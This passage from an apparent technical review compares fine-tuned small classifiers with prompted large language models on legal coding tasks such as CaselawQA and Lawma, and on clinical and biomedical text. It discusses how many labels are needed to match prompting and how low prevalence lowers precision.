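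With a break-even point of 9,000, a model trained on 1,000 labels may therefore be a point or so behind the prompted model, a gap many users would accept. For the same reason, on easy, familiar tasks a small improvement in prompted models can push the break-even point past any number of labels a user could afford.

All these counts somewhat understate the number of labelled texts needed. Uddin and colleagues used another 1,024 labelled texts to choose training settings, and Pecher and colleagues' numbers also include only training labels.

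Pecher and colleagues link the high label counts to having only two categories. But their two-category tasks also differ from the rest in other ways, since BoolQ requires reading a passage and MRPC requires comparing two sentences. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, found the opposite pattern against a newer prompted model, with more labels needed as the number of categories grew.

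### Training the prompted model itself

The last column of the table covers a third option, which Pecher and colleagues call instruction-tuning, though Wei and colleagues had used that term for training on many tasks at once. Pecher and colleagues took three models that already follow instructions (Flan-T5, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B) and trained each one further on the labels of a single task, with each example written as a prompt and the category name as the answer. The trained model then classifies new texts from a prompt, with or without demonstrations.

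After training on only ten labels, these models scored close to what they reached with the full dataset. With a small number of labels, they consistently beat the general models that had no such training. Ordinary fine-tuning needed between 40 and 20,000 labels to catch up, and on four datasets it never led by more than the spread between runs. Flan-T5, the smallest of the three, often matched or beat the other two. The approach took roughly four to ten times as much computation as fine-tuning BERT or RoBERTa. Like T-Few on RAFT, the models still had to train on the few labels they needed.

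A large model can also write the training examples. In *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*, Pecher, Cegin and colleagues (2026) gave LLaMA-3 70B ten human-labelled texts at a time and had it write new labelled texts in 11 languages. Small models trained on as few as 50 of these scored higher on average than LLaMA-3 70B did when it classified texts itself from an instruction. Sentiment was again the exception, with a fine-tuned small model staying about 5 points behind in English and German. Generated examples also stopped helping sooner than human-labelled ones because they were less varied, so they can supplement a small labelled set but not replace a large one.

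### Measuring a prompt in labels

*How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* (Le Scao and Rush, 2021) introduced the idea of expressing a prompt's value in labelled examples. It compares two ways of fine-tuning the same model, RoBERTa-large. One adds a new, untrained layer that outputs a category. The other uses a sentence with a gap, as PET does, and trains the model to fill in a word that stands for the category. Both need labels, and the prompt is used to train the model, so the study does not measure few-shot prompting.

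They trained both versions on growing sets of labels and drew a curve of score against labels for each. If the version with the extra layer needs 1,000 labels to reach 80% and the version with the prompt needs 400, the prompt is worth 600 labels at that level. Averaging this gap over all the scores that both versions reach, from $a$ to $b$, gives

$$\frac{1}{b-a}\int_a^b \left(n_{\text{layer}}(s) - n_{\text{prompt}}(s)\right)ds$$

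where $n(s)$ is the number of labels a version needs to reach score $s$.

On MNLI, a very large dataset for testing whether one sentence follows from another, the prompt was worth about 3,500 labels. It was worth 752 on BoolQ and 90 on CB, which has only 250 examples. On WiC, where the task is to decide whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, it was worth minus 424, meaning the prompt made performance worse.

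Le Scao and Rush also replaced the answer words, such as "yes" and "no", with random first names. The prompt kept nearly all its benefit on MNLI, where the model had thousands of labels from which to learn what each name stood for, but lost most of it on CB, which has far fewer labels. Meaningful category names therefore help most when labels are scarce, which is also when people turn to few-shot prompting.

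The effect still appeared on SST2 in 2026 experiments by Uddin and colleagues, where fine-tuning through a prompt reached 94.00% with 512 training labels, almost matching ordinary fine-tuning with 8,192. On AG News, using a prompt made no useful difference.

Pecher and colleagues also measured a method's advantage as a number of labels, but they compared a small model that is fine-tuned with a large one that is not. They ran many more repeats than Le Scao and Rush, who had trained each version four times.

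### Specialised texts and what the models had seen

None of the eight break-even datasets contains text that only a specialist can label, but an earlier comparison includes some. Edwards and Camacho-Collados (2024), in *Language Models for Text Classification*, tested models on 16 datasets, including EU legislation, medical abstracts and Welsh safeguarding reports (about protecting vulnerable people). They prompted models with no demonstrations and with one per category, and fine-tuned smaller models on one labelled example per category and on the full training set.

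With one label per category, the best prompted model, Flan-T5, averaged 41.6 in macro-F1 and the larger RoBERTa only 27.8. With all the labels, RoBERTa averaged 65.7. On the specialised datasets, the scores (macro-F1 multiplied by 100) were:

| Texts | Categories | Flan-T5, zero-shot | Flan-T5, one example per category | RoBERTa, full training set | Training labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU legislation | 10 | 23.3 | 35.2 | 60.1 | 45,000 |
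| Cancer research | 10 | 28.6 | 31.9 | 41.4 | 12,456 |
| Medical abstracts | 23 | 28.3 | 24.1 | 41.5 | 9,390 |
| Safeguarding reports, broad themes | 5 | 32.6 | 36.0 | 89.5 | 5,719 |
| Safeguarding reports, narrow themes | 10 | 25.3 | 26.5 | 51.5 | 5,719 |

The safeguarding passages are the closest to the aircraft log, at an average of 18 tokens each. With no demonstrations, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 34.0 on the broad themes, barely better than Flan-T5, and 36.6 on the narrow ones, where its lead was clear. Both scores are well below RoBERTa's. Themes like these depend on what the people who defined them meant, and a list of names conveys little of that. Scores are available only for one label per category and for thousands of labels, so we can't tell whether RoBERTa needed 200 of the 5,719 labels or all of them.

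Edwards and Camacho-Collados's results also help assess the effect of exposure to test data. Flan-T5 had already trained on two of their datasets, AG News and IMDB film reviews. On IMDB it scored 94.8 with no examples in the prompt, against 95.5 for RoBERTa tuned on the full training set. On the datasets it had not trained on, it trailed the best tuned model by an average of about 25 points in micro-F1, which counts every prediction equally.

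The same exposure affects the break-even study. On AG News, RoBERTa needed 300 labels to overtake few-shot prompting with Flan-T5, but only 100 to overtake Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B and 50 to overtake the largest models. The table's figure of 300 therefore comes from a comparison with a model that had already learned the task from other people's labels. Flan-T5 was also the strongest few-shot model on SST2, and Pecher and colleagues suspect that exposure helped there too, though they could not establish which models had seen which datasets. A small tuned model might need fewer labels to break even on a private maintenance log, where no model has had this advantage.

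On the other hand, the age of the prompted models tends to make the break-even points too low. The strongest was GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model from July 2024. Every model also received the same prompt, which Pecher and colleagues had developed on Mistral-7B. They found that prompt format had the largest influence on the scores, so prompts fitted to each model might have raised the break-even points. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) reports that newer models given only a prompt could replace the published classifier on about a quarter of the test sets.

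The order of the tasks is probably more reliable than the numbers. The finding most likely to last is that the break-even point varies by a factor of a hundred or more between tasks, because that variation reflects the shape of the curves rather than the quality of one generation of models.

### A small model with a large one in reserve

A user can combine the two kinds of model. *Best of Both Worlds* (Mathur, Popuri and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system at the retailer Walmart that uses both to sort free-text survey responses into 16 topics. The team fine-tuned RoBERTa on 21,000 labelled responses, used another 9,000 for validation and tested on about 10,000.

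RoBERTa reached an F1 of 96. GPT-3.5 scored 79 with an instruction alone and at best 83 in tests that varied the number of demonstrations and put several responses into each request. In a combined system, RoBERTa classified every response and passed one on to GPT-3.5 only when RoBERTa's confidence was below 0.5. This system scored 97.5 and cost 4.4% as much to run as GPT-3.5 alone.

GPT-3.5, though weaker overall, could plausibly improve RoBERTa's results because it received only the responses RoBERTa was least confident about, and some of those are easy for a model with broader knowledge. If F1 is treated as accuracy, RoBERTa got about 400 of the 10,000 responses wrong and the combination about 250. If 4.4% of the cost means that roughly 440 responses were passed on, GPT-3.5 must have been right on about 150 more of them than RoBERTa.

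Mathur and colleagues also examined 100 responses that RoBERTa had classified correctly and GPT-3.5 had not. In 42, GPT-3.5 had chosen a topic that was too general. Another 35 were very short or depended on knowing the company. One was the single word "snack", which RoBERTa filed under benefits and GPT-3.5 under no complaint. In the remaining 23, a word had misled GPT-3.5, as when it put a request to "train on the equipment" under equipment instead of development. The "snack" response is sparse in the same way as an entry in the aircraft log, and RoBERTa had learned the company's convention from labels.

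The cost figure leaves out the labelling, which Mathur and colleagues estimated at $11,000. GPT-3.5 with only an instruction cost $16 for 10,000 responses. At that price, a company would have to classify about 7 million responses before the savings covered the cost of the labels. The benefit of labelling here was a 13-point gain in accuracy over the best GPT-3.5 result.

GPT-3.5 is also several generations old, and a current model might close much of that gap. But Mathur and colleagues never tried fewer than 21,000 training labels. In the break-even study, the small tuned model overtook few-shot prompting with 300 labels or fewer on every dataset with more than two categories, so Walmart might have got most of the benefit for a small part of the $11,000.

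## US court opinions: 260 legal coding tasks

Court opinions need a trained reader, whereas almost anyone could label the texts in the break-even study. Scholars "code" each opinion by recording the area of law, who won, and whether the outcome was liberal or conservative. They often give this work to law students, who can label dozens of documents an hour. *Lawma* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Nanda and colleagues, 2024) turned two databases of these codes into a benchmark called CaselawQA. In results updated in April 2025, small tuned models beat every large prompted model tested. On most of the tasks examined closely, 1,000 labels or fewer were enough for a tuned model to match the best prompted one. A newer prompted model has since come close on some of the same variables.

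Opinions contain plenty of text, but labels are scarce, and so are examples of many categories. For instance, few decisions overrule a precedent.

### From codebooks to multiple-choice questions

The labels come from the Supreme Court Database, which covers decisions since 1946, and the US Courts of Appeals Database, a sample of decisions from the courts one level below. Donald Songer created the second, which is often called the Songer database. Each has a codebook that defines every variable and its permitted values. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues made each variable a task. They adapted the codebook's definition into an instruction, listed the permitted values as answer choices, and treated the human coder's entry as the correct answer. They count 260 tasks, but their breakdown of 38 for the Supreme Court and 232 for the appeals courts adds up to 270.

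One task asks whether a Supreme Court decision overruled one of the Court's own precedents. Under the instruction, which follows the codebook, an opinion also counts if it calls a precedent "disapproved" or "no longer good law". It does not count if the Court merely distinguishes a precedent, meaning it finds the earlier case too different to apply. The prompt has to include this definition because a layperson might well count a distinguished precedent as a rejected one. After the instruction come the full majority opinion, the question, the choices "A. Yes" and "B. No", and a request to think step by step before answering.

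Coders had recorded many variables for each of the 24,916 cases, which produced 718,971 questions with answers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used 70% of the cases for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing, so no test opinion appeared in the training set. The main test has 10,000 questions, half from each database. More than a quarter of the tasks have over ten possible answers.

Many variables almost always take the same value. To stop models from scoring well by always guessing that value, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues randomly discarded cases from the most common category until it was no larger than all the others combined. That guess is then right at most half the time. In one appeals-court task they kept only 0.13% of the cases in the most common category, which implies that always guessing it would have been right about 99.9% of the time on the original data.

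Subsampling makes the scores a better measure of a model's ability but a worse measure of its usefulness on a real collection. Suppose a classifier finds 90% of the decisions that overrule a precedent and wrongly flags 10% of the others. On a balanced test, it is 90% accurate. If only 20 of 1,000 real opinions overrule a precedent, it finds 18 of them and wrongly flags 98 others, so about five in six of its positive answers are wrong.

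### Prompted models and the constant guess

The large models were prompted with an instruction and an opinion but no examples, and scored between 70% and 78%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best. A constant guess scored 40%. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues judged the prompted results generally too poor for legal research, though they used the same prompt format for every model and task.

The open model Llama 3.1 405B averaged 76% but did no better than a constant guess on 58 of the 260 tasks. Claude scored below 75% on one of the simpler tasks, naming the issue area of a Supreme Court case. It did no better than a constant guess at classifying the decision under review as liberal or conservative. That task requires working out the lower court's decision from the Supreme Court's account of it, then applying the codebook's definitions of "liberal" and "conservative".

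Unfamiliar language is unlikely to be the main cause. US court opinions are public, and general models have probably trained on many of them. The two databases are public too, so if exposure to the test data affected the results, it should have helped the prompted models.

### Long documents and few-shot prompting

Long documents leave little room for demonstrations. The Llama 3 models accept up to 131,072 tokens, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens for each opinion and its question. At that length, a prompt can hold 15 demonstrations plus the opinion to classify. Some of the tasks have dozens of categories, so 15 demonstrations cannot illustrate them all, as with RAFT's banking queries.

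Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared three prompts on Llama models of different sizes. The first asked for an immediate answer, the second added 15 demonstrations, and the third asked the model to reason first, without demonstrations. Demonstrations worked best for models with up to 3 billion parameters. Reasoning worked better for models with 8 billion or more, and Llama 3.3 70B gained nothing from the demonstrations. The researchers did not combine demonstrations with reasoning, because that would have required writing out the reasoning for every demonstration.

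The length of the opinions may explain the result, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest, but demonstrations have also failed on short legal texts. In *LAMUS*, Wang, Pobbathi and Chen (2026) classified single sentences from Texas criminal opinions as fact, issue, rule, analysis, conclusion or other. They tried between 1 and 100 demonstrations. Llama-3-8B scored 65% with an instruction alone, 46% with demonstrations and 76% when it had to justify each answer. SaulLM-54B, a model trained on legal text, fell from 67% to 65% with demonstrations. After fine-tuning on 2,585 labelled sentences, Llama-3-8B reached 85%.

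Weaknesses in the study make the size of the drop uncertain. The demonstrations came in groups of five, one per category, although the task has six categories. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored exactly 5.41% with all three prompts, which suggests that the scoring program could not read its answers. Still, the result shows that room for more examples does not guarantee a benefit.

Long opinions can also be a problem when the prompt contains no demonstrations. Ortega, Joshi and Borkowski (2025), in *Large-language memorization during the classification of United States Supreme Court cases*, sorted Supreme Court decisions into 15 topics. Their prompted Llama 3 could take in only about 2,000 to 4,000 tokens, while the median decision had 5,552. It reached 55% at best, compared with 79% for a tuned version of LegalBERT, a small model pretrained on legal text. This is weak evidence, partly because the paper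 attributes the 55% score to one prompting method in the text and another in the results table.

### The Lawma models

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned six open models, which they named Lawma, on all 260 tasks at once. The training set had about 553,000 labelled questions, or roughly 2,100 per task.

| Model | Trained on the tasks? | CaselawQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | n/a | 40% |
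| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 71% |
| GPT-4o | No | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No | 76% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 76% |
| DeepSeek R1 | No | 77% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | 78% |
| Lawma 135M | Yes | 82% to 83% |
| Lawma 8B | Yes | 86% |
| Lawma 70B | Yes | 88% |

Fine-tuning improved the 8-billion-parameter Llama by 27 points, more than the 17-point gap between the prompted 8-billion and 405-billion Llama models. Among the fine-tuned models, tripling the size typically added about one point.

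The smallest Lawma model has 135 million weights, and the paper gives its accuracy as 82% in one place and 83% in another. The conference version, *LAWMA* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Nanda and colleagues, 2025), gives 77%, one point below Claude. The claim that even a tiny tuned model beats every commercial one therefore depends on which version is right. Lawma 8B beat Claude by eight or nine points in both versions.

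Few researchers could collect 553,000 labels for a new project, so a second experiment, which used at most 1,000 labels per task, is more relevant to most of them. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues chose ten tasks of particular interest to legal scholars, six from the Supreme Court and four from the appeals courts. For each task, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 10, 50, 100, 250, 500 and 1,000 labels, five times at each size. With 1,000 labels or fewer, the tuned model matched or beat Claude on seven of the ten tasks, and its accuracy was still rising at 1,000. Labelling 1,000 documents takes about 42 hours at two dozen an hour.

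These break-even points are imprecise. Claude was expensive to run, so each of the ten scores in the conference version rests on only 100 test questions, which gives a margin of error of 8 or 9 points at an accuracy of 75%. The label counts also exclude the validation labels used to decide when to stop training the tuned models. The conference version put the usual requirement at a few dozen to a few hundred labels, and the revision raised it to between a few hundred and a thousand.

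On the three remaining tasks, 1,000 labels were not enough. Labels from other tasks could help, however, because questions about the same courts overlap and an example labelled for one can be useful for another. On seven of the ten tasks, a model trained for one pass over all the training data did better than a model trained only on that task.

### Training on the wrong court

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how useful those related labels are when the target tasks are missing from the training set. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on every appeals-court task and tested it on the Supreme Court tasks. Training ran for 3,096 steps of at least 64 labelled questions each, or at least 198,000 in total.

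| Model | Labels used for training | Accuracy on Supreme Court tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Appeals courts only | 64% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | None | About 80% |
| Lawma 8B | Both courts | About 89% |

The appeals-court labels added 14 points, but the model was still 16 points behind a prompted Claude and 25 points behind Lawma 8B, which had trained on both courts. In the single-task experiment, 1,000 or fewer labels made for the task itself were enough to match Claude on at least three of the six Supreme Court tasks. This strongly supports the claim that the labels' applicability to the task matters more than their quantity.

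Training on more appeals-court data could even reduce accuracy on Supreme Court tasks. In an earlier run, reported in the conference version, average accuracy on Supreme Court tasks rose by 18.8 points during the first fifth of the appeals-court training. It then fell to 11.3 points above where it started, while accuracy on the appeals-court tasks kept rising. The model was probably learning conventions specific to the appeals-court codebook.

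The two databases differ in their courts, questions and answer choices, so the transfer test can't show which difference mattered most. The comparison behind the 25-point gap also slightly favours Lawma 8B, which was trained for three passes through its data, while the appeals-court model was trained for only one.

Training on legal text without labels for the task helped even less. SaulLM-54B, which was trained on a large amount of legal text and on general legal instructions, scored only 47% on CaselawQA. It beat the general model it was built from by 4 points but scored below the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

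### How often human coders agree

Human coders make mistakes and disagree, so 100% accuracy is not a realistic target. For some appeals-court variables, the Songer database lists how often two coders gave the same answer. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared these rates with Lawma 8B's accuracy, which they adjusted for the subsampling because the coders had worked with the original mix of cases.

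| Appeals-court variable | Agreement between coders | Lawma 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the evidence | 76.0% | 78.7% |
| Where the case began | 83.2% | 80.1% |
| Liberal or conservative outcome | 94.0% | 80.5% |
| Treatment of the lower court's decision | 95.2% | 91.1% |
| General issue | 97.6% | 93.2% |
| Circuit | 100.0% | 93.2% |

Across the appeals-court tasks with known agreement rates, Lawma 8B scored an average of 7.6 points below the rate at which human coders agreed with each other. It compared best with the coders on some of the variables they found hardest. On ideological direction, coders agreed 94% of the time and the model scored more than 13 points lower, so ambiguous cases can't explain most of its errors.

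Where coders disagree, as in the wind-power case, more labels of the same kind would not help much, but clearer rules or corrected labels might. Wang and colleagues tried to correct existing labels. Trained student annotators had labelled the Texas sentences, and GPT-4 then checked 4,042 of them and flagged 1,058 as possibly wrong. People reviewed these and changed 273, or 6.8% of the set. Wang and colleagues estimate that many more labels were wrong, about 785 (19.4%), and attribute the difference to errors found in further manual checks. But the reviewers also found exactly 785 of the flagged labels to be correct, so the higher estimate may be a mistake. Wang and colleagues did not report how much the corrections improved a trained classifier.

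### Formal and grand reasoning in 2023

An earlier study, *Modeling Legal Reasoning* (Thalken, Stiglitz and colleagues, 2023), classified how the Supreme Court interprets statutes, a task that law students found hard to do consistently. In "formal" reasoning, the judge applies the text as a rule and leaves its consequences to the legislature. In "grand" reasoning, the judge also considers the law's purpose and its social, political and economic effects. A third category, "none", covered paragraphs with neither kind of reasoning.

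Four upper-year law students labelled 2,748 paragraphs. They needed weeks of practice before their answers became consistent, and agreement rose after they received a chart that divided the decision into a series of questions. Their final agreement was 0.63 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does but works with more than two labellers.

Thalken and colleagues fine-tuned small models on three quarters of the paragraphs and tested them on the rest, repeating this with five divisions of the data. LegalBERT did best, with a macro-F1 of 0.70. They gave GPT-4 three prompts based on the students' materials. It scored 0.22 with the category definitions, 0.34 with the decision chart's steps and 0.45 with the students' examples.

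Those figures seem to understate GPT-4's performance and exaggerate the benefit of the examples. Macro-F1 should be the average of the three category scores, and GPT-4's averages are 0.46, 0.49 and 0.48. The reported figures may be lower because the scoring program treated unusable answers as additional categories. Using these averages, LegalBERT was still more than 20 points ahead, and the examples made almost no difference.

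GPT-4 had particular trouble with formal reasoning, the rarest category at 12% of paragraphs. With the definitions in its prompt, it found 81% of the formal paragraphs, but only 23% of the paragraphs it labelled formal were correct. Thalken and colleagues concluded that difficult, specialised classification still needed expert labels. That was reasonable for the models of 2023, but they did not try to improve the prompt they had adapted from the students' instructions.

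### A newer model on the Songer database

There appear to be no published CaselawQA scores for models released in 2026. The newest models in the comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5, date from February 2025, and several generations have followed. Newer models do have scores on other legal benchmarks, and on 13 October 2026 Claude Fable 5 led Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026) ranking with 88.56%. LegalBench is a different set of legal reasoning tasks, so this figure is not comparable with Lawma 70B's 88%.

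The closest recent evidence comes from *Appealing to Large-Language-Model-as-Judge* (Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec, 2026), in which political scientists used Qwen3-235B, an open model from mid-2025, to code the appeals courts' published opinions. They prompted the model with instructions based on the two databases' codebooks, without fine-tuning it, and compared its output with the Songer database's roughly 23,000 hand-coded cases.

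The main change Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec made was to ask the model for facts about the case rather than whether the outcome was liberal or conservative. That label depends on codebook rules that can conflict with ordinary usage. For example, a decision for an environmental group against a government regulation could be called liberal because the group won or conservative because the regulation lost. In a tax case, the model first identifies the issue and whether the court affirmed or reversed the decision below. In a second pass, it identifies the taxpayer as the party whose success determines the direction and records whether the taxpayer brought the appeal. If the taxpayer appealed and the court reversed, the taxpayer won. An ordinary computer program then applies the codebook rule that a win for a taxpayer is conservative.

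| Appeals-court variable | Qwen3-235B, prompted | Lawma 8B, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| General issue | 90.2% | 93.2% |
| Liberal or conservative outcome | 81.9% | 80.5% |

The prompted model performs about as well as the tuned one on these two variables, though the comparison is approximate because the test cases differ. Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec also accepted either answer in the roughly 15% of cases where the human coders had recorded two issues, but this appears to have made only a small difference. Adding labelled examples to the prompt did not improve performance, even though the model could process nearly every opinion in full.

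This approach still used labels. Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec hand-coded 226 cases on all the variables and revised the instructions until accuracy on those cases stopped improving. They then made small changes after a trial on about 5,000 Songer cases. They adjusted the prompts without using about three quarters of the database. The 226 hand-coded cases are a modest number, similar to what some of the single-task models needed, but the same cases served for every variable. Coding about 440,000 opinions cost roughly $3,000 and took a week.

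The method did much worse on detailed categories. With more than 200 narrow issue codes to choose from, the model matched the human coders only 54% of the time. Fine-tuning does not easily solve this. Ortega and colleagues' best fine-tuned models reached 62% on the Supreme Court's 279 detailed categories after training on about 8,400 decisions.

Some of the prompted model's apparent errors may be errors in the human codes. Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec checked the model's codes and the human codes against the federal courts' administrative records. On the outcome of the appeal, the model agreed with the records in 88.9% of cases and the human coders in 88.3%. On the issue in civil cases, the figures were 87.0% and 85.6%. The human coders did far better on appeals from government agencies, agreeing with the records in 83% of cases, compared with 57% for the model. In these appeals, the model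 tended to record the underlying dispute, such as a labour or civil rights claim, while the records classify them by type of regulation.

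## Clinical notes and biomedical papers

Clinical notes, unlike court opinions, are private, terse and full of shorthand, and usually only a clinician can label them. Small tuned models have outperformed prompted models in most published comparisons on clinical and biomedical text. The main exception is a 2026 benchmark in which prompted models predicted deaths and readmissions from hospital notes at least as well as tuned ones.

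### Shorthand, negation and privacy

When clinicians in Oxford's hospitals prescribe an antibiotic, they type the reason into a short text box. Yuan, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers and large language models are efficient feature extractors*, collected 826,533 of these prescriptions and found 86,611 different wordings. "CAP" (community-acquired pneumonia), "LRTI" (lower respiratory tract infection) and "chest infection" all describe infections in the chest. Misspellings such as "c. dififcile" were common, and a question mark, as in "? UTI", meant the clinician was unsure. Some informative entries were very rare, such as "Ludwig's angina", an infection of the floor of the mouth, which appeared 27 times.

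Two clinical researchers sorted the 4,000 most common wordings into 11 categories, mostly by the site of the infection. Their agreement averaged a kappa of 0.80 but fell to 0.55 in one category, and an infection specialist settled the disagreements. A small BERT model, pretrained on medical text and fine-tuned on these labels, reached an F1 of 0.97, weighted towards the common categories. GPT-4 scored 0.71 with an instruction alone. At a hospital 30 miles away, the BERT model scored 0.98 and GPT-4 scored 0.86.

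The 4,000 labelled wordings cover 84% of the Oxford prescriptions, so most of the test prescriptions probably repeated an exact wording from the training set. This makes the test easy for a tuned model, but a hospital would benefit from the same repetition in practice. If it labels the most frequent wordings first, each label covers far more prescriptions than it would in a random sample. GPT-4 received no examples in its prompt, so the study does not show how much a few would have helped.

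Negation is another difficulty. "No fever" contains the word "fever" but means the opposite, and a note that doesn't mention fever doesn't show whether the patient had one. Spiero, Rijk and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of local large language models for extraction of signs and symptoms*, therefore used three categories (present, absent and not reported) for nine symptoms in the notes of Dutch general practitioners. With 1,600 training notes, their best tuned model averaged a macro-F1 of 0.74, and they judged that it needed at least 800. It did worse on rare symptoms. Only 1% of the patients had confusion recorded as present, which leaves about 16 positive examples in 1,600 notes. Spiero and colleagues also tried prompting, with very poor results (0.08), but they used small models that they had converted to generate text, so this is weak evidence about large ones.

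Privacy limits which models a hospital can use. *Large Language Models for Health Care Text Classification* (Sakai and Lam, 2026), a review of 65 studies, found that researchers most often protected clinical notes by removing identifying details. Running the model on their own machines was almost as common, and a few used a secure cloud service. Running a model locally rules out commercial models available only online, which is one reason many clinical studies have tested prompting on small or ageing open models.

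### Millions of labelled referrals in Chile

Villena, Bravo-Marquez and Dunstan (2025), in *NLP modeling recommendations for restricted data availability in clinical settings*, asked which method suits a hospital that can use only some of its data. They worked with referrals from Chile's public waiting list, which average about 20 tokens. One task was to decide whether the law guarantees treatment of the patient's problem within a fixed time, and the other was to assign the referral to one of 48 medical specialties. The training sets held 1.7 million and 3.4 million labelled referrals.

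They fine-tuned three versions of RoBERTa, each with 125 million weights, and prompted two Llama models with 70 billion each. The prompts had either no examples or five randomly chosen ones. The scores are macro-F1 multiplied by 100.

| Model | Labelled examples | Legal priority | Specialty |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, multilingual | Full training set | 88.9 | 51.7 |
| RoBERTa, Spanish | Full training set | 88.6 | 52.5 |
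| RoBERTa, Spanish clinical | Full training set | 88.8 | 53.8 |
| Llama 2 | None | 6.5 | 31.4 |
| Llama 2 | Five | 56.7 | 31.9 |
| Llama 3 | None | 36.9 | 38.5 |
| Llama 3 | Five | 47.6 | 48.5 |

The tuned models scored higher on both tasks, but the size of the gap on legal priority is hard to interpret. With two categories, always giving the more common answer scores at least 33. Llama 2 scored 6.5, which suggests that the scoring program could not parse most of its answers. The five demonstrations may therefore have helped mainly by showing the expected format.

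The specialty result is more favourable to prompting. Five demonstrations can cover only a few of the 48 specialties, yet Llama 3 came within about 5 points of a model trained on 3.4 million labels. That model scored only 53.8, possibly because many referrals don't contain enough information to identify the specialty.

Villena and colleagues also trained the small models on growing portions of the data. A small portion was enough for nearly the full score on legal priority, but the score on specialty kept rising almost linearly as they added data. Both tasks used texts from the same waiting list, so the value of more labels depended on the classification task.

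Unlabelled text helped much less. Villena and colleagues continued pretraining each small model on 3.4 million unlabelled referrals, which took almost ten hours on one graphics processor. The changes in score on the two tasks ranged from −0.9 to +0.7 points. They recommended prompting only for hospitals with no labelled data, which is sound advice for the Llama models they tested but may not hold for stronger ones.

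### Twenty-nine patients with an intellectual disability

Someone studying a rare condition may have only a few dozen positive cases. Edwards, Pardiñas and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model–Supported Identification of Intellectual Disabilities in Clinical Free-Text Summaries*, looked for signs of intellectual disability in summaries about psychiatric patients. An expert read 314 summaries, averaging 190 tokens, and found evidence of a disability in 29. Some of those 29 named the disability, while others mentioned only an IQ score or a special school.

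To avoid uploading the notes, Edwards and colleagues ran two open models themselves, Flan-T5 with 11 billion parameters and LLaMA 2 with 70 billion. In the simplest prompt, they asked whether the patient displayed any evidence of intellectual disability. In other versions, they added a medical definition with a list of typical signs, two examples (one for each answer), or both.

They also split the task into two steps. They first prompted the model to extract the evidence, for example "IQ of 65", or to answer "No evidence", and then prompted it for a yes or no based on that extract alone. In every row below, the prompt for the final yes or no contained the definition and two demonstrations.

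| Model | Text classified | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | Full summary | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Flan-T5 | Extract, prompted with the definition | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Flan-T5 | Extract, prompted with the definition and two demonstrations | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| LLaMA 2 | Full summary | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| LLaMA 2 | Extract, prompted with the definition and two demonstrations | 0.21 | 0.86 | 0.33 |

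Adding two demonstrations to the extraction prompt raised Flan-T5's F1 from 0.25 to 0.86, one of the largest effects of demonstrations in these studies. The demonstrations probably showed the model what counts as evidence. LLaMA 2 did far worse despite its size. On full summaries, it flagged about 160 patients, including only 20 of the 29 it was meant to find.

Simply searching the summaries for "IQ" and "mental handicap" gave an F1 of 0.845, close to the prompted model's 0.86. With only 29 positive cases, the difference amounts to about one patient. The 0.86 was also the best result from 20 combinations of prompts, all scored on the same 314 summaries, so getting it took 314 labels, not two. Edwards and colleagues did not fine-tune a model for comparison.

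The expert needed about ten hours for the 314 summaries, and the model needed about five minutes. Having a person judge the short extracts took about 20 minutes in total. It raised LLaMA 2's best F1 from 0.45 to 0.71 but hardly changed the result for Flan-T5.

Edwards and colleagues also checked the results against genetic data from 547 of the patients. Patients whom the automatic method flagged had far more new mutations in genes linked to developmental disorders. This check is useful because it does not depend on the expert's labels, but it rests on three mutations among 16 flagged patients. The researchers also rechecked seven patients whom the expert had labelled as disabled but the extract-and-review method had not. Three had no evidence of a disability in their notes, so some of the apparent misses were errors in the labels.

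### Why rare conditions produce false alarms

About 9% of those summaries were positive. Many conditions are much rarer, and false alarms can then outnumber the true cases, as in the example of decisions that overrule a precedent. Let $s$ be the classifier's sensitivity (another name for recall), $c$ its specificity (the share of notes without the condition that it correctly leaves unflagged) and $\pi$ the prevalence, or share of notes with the condition. Then

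$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose a prompted model has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and a hospital runs it on 10,000 notes.

| Prevalence | True cases flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 500 | 2% |

Among 10,000 notes at 1% prevalence, 100 describe the condition and the model finds 90 of them. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495 notes, so only 90 of its 585 flags are right.

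A team that tests its prompt on 100 positive and 100 negative notes would get the result in the first row of the table and expect a precision of 95%. A balanced test can still measure sensitivity and specificity, and the formula then gives the precision at the real prevalence. However, 100 negative notes are too few to reliably distinguish a specificity of 98% from 99%. At 1% prevalence and 90% sensitivity, that difference raises precision from 31% to 48%.

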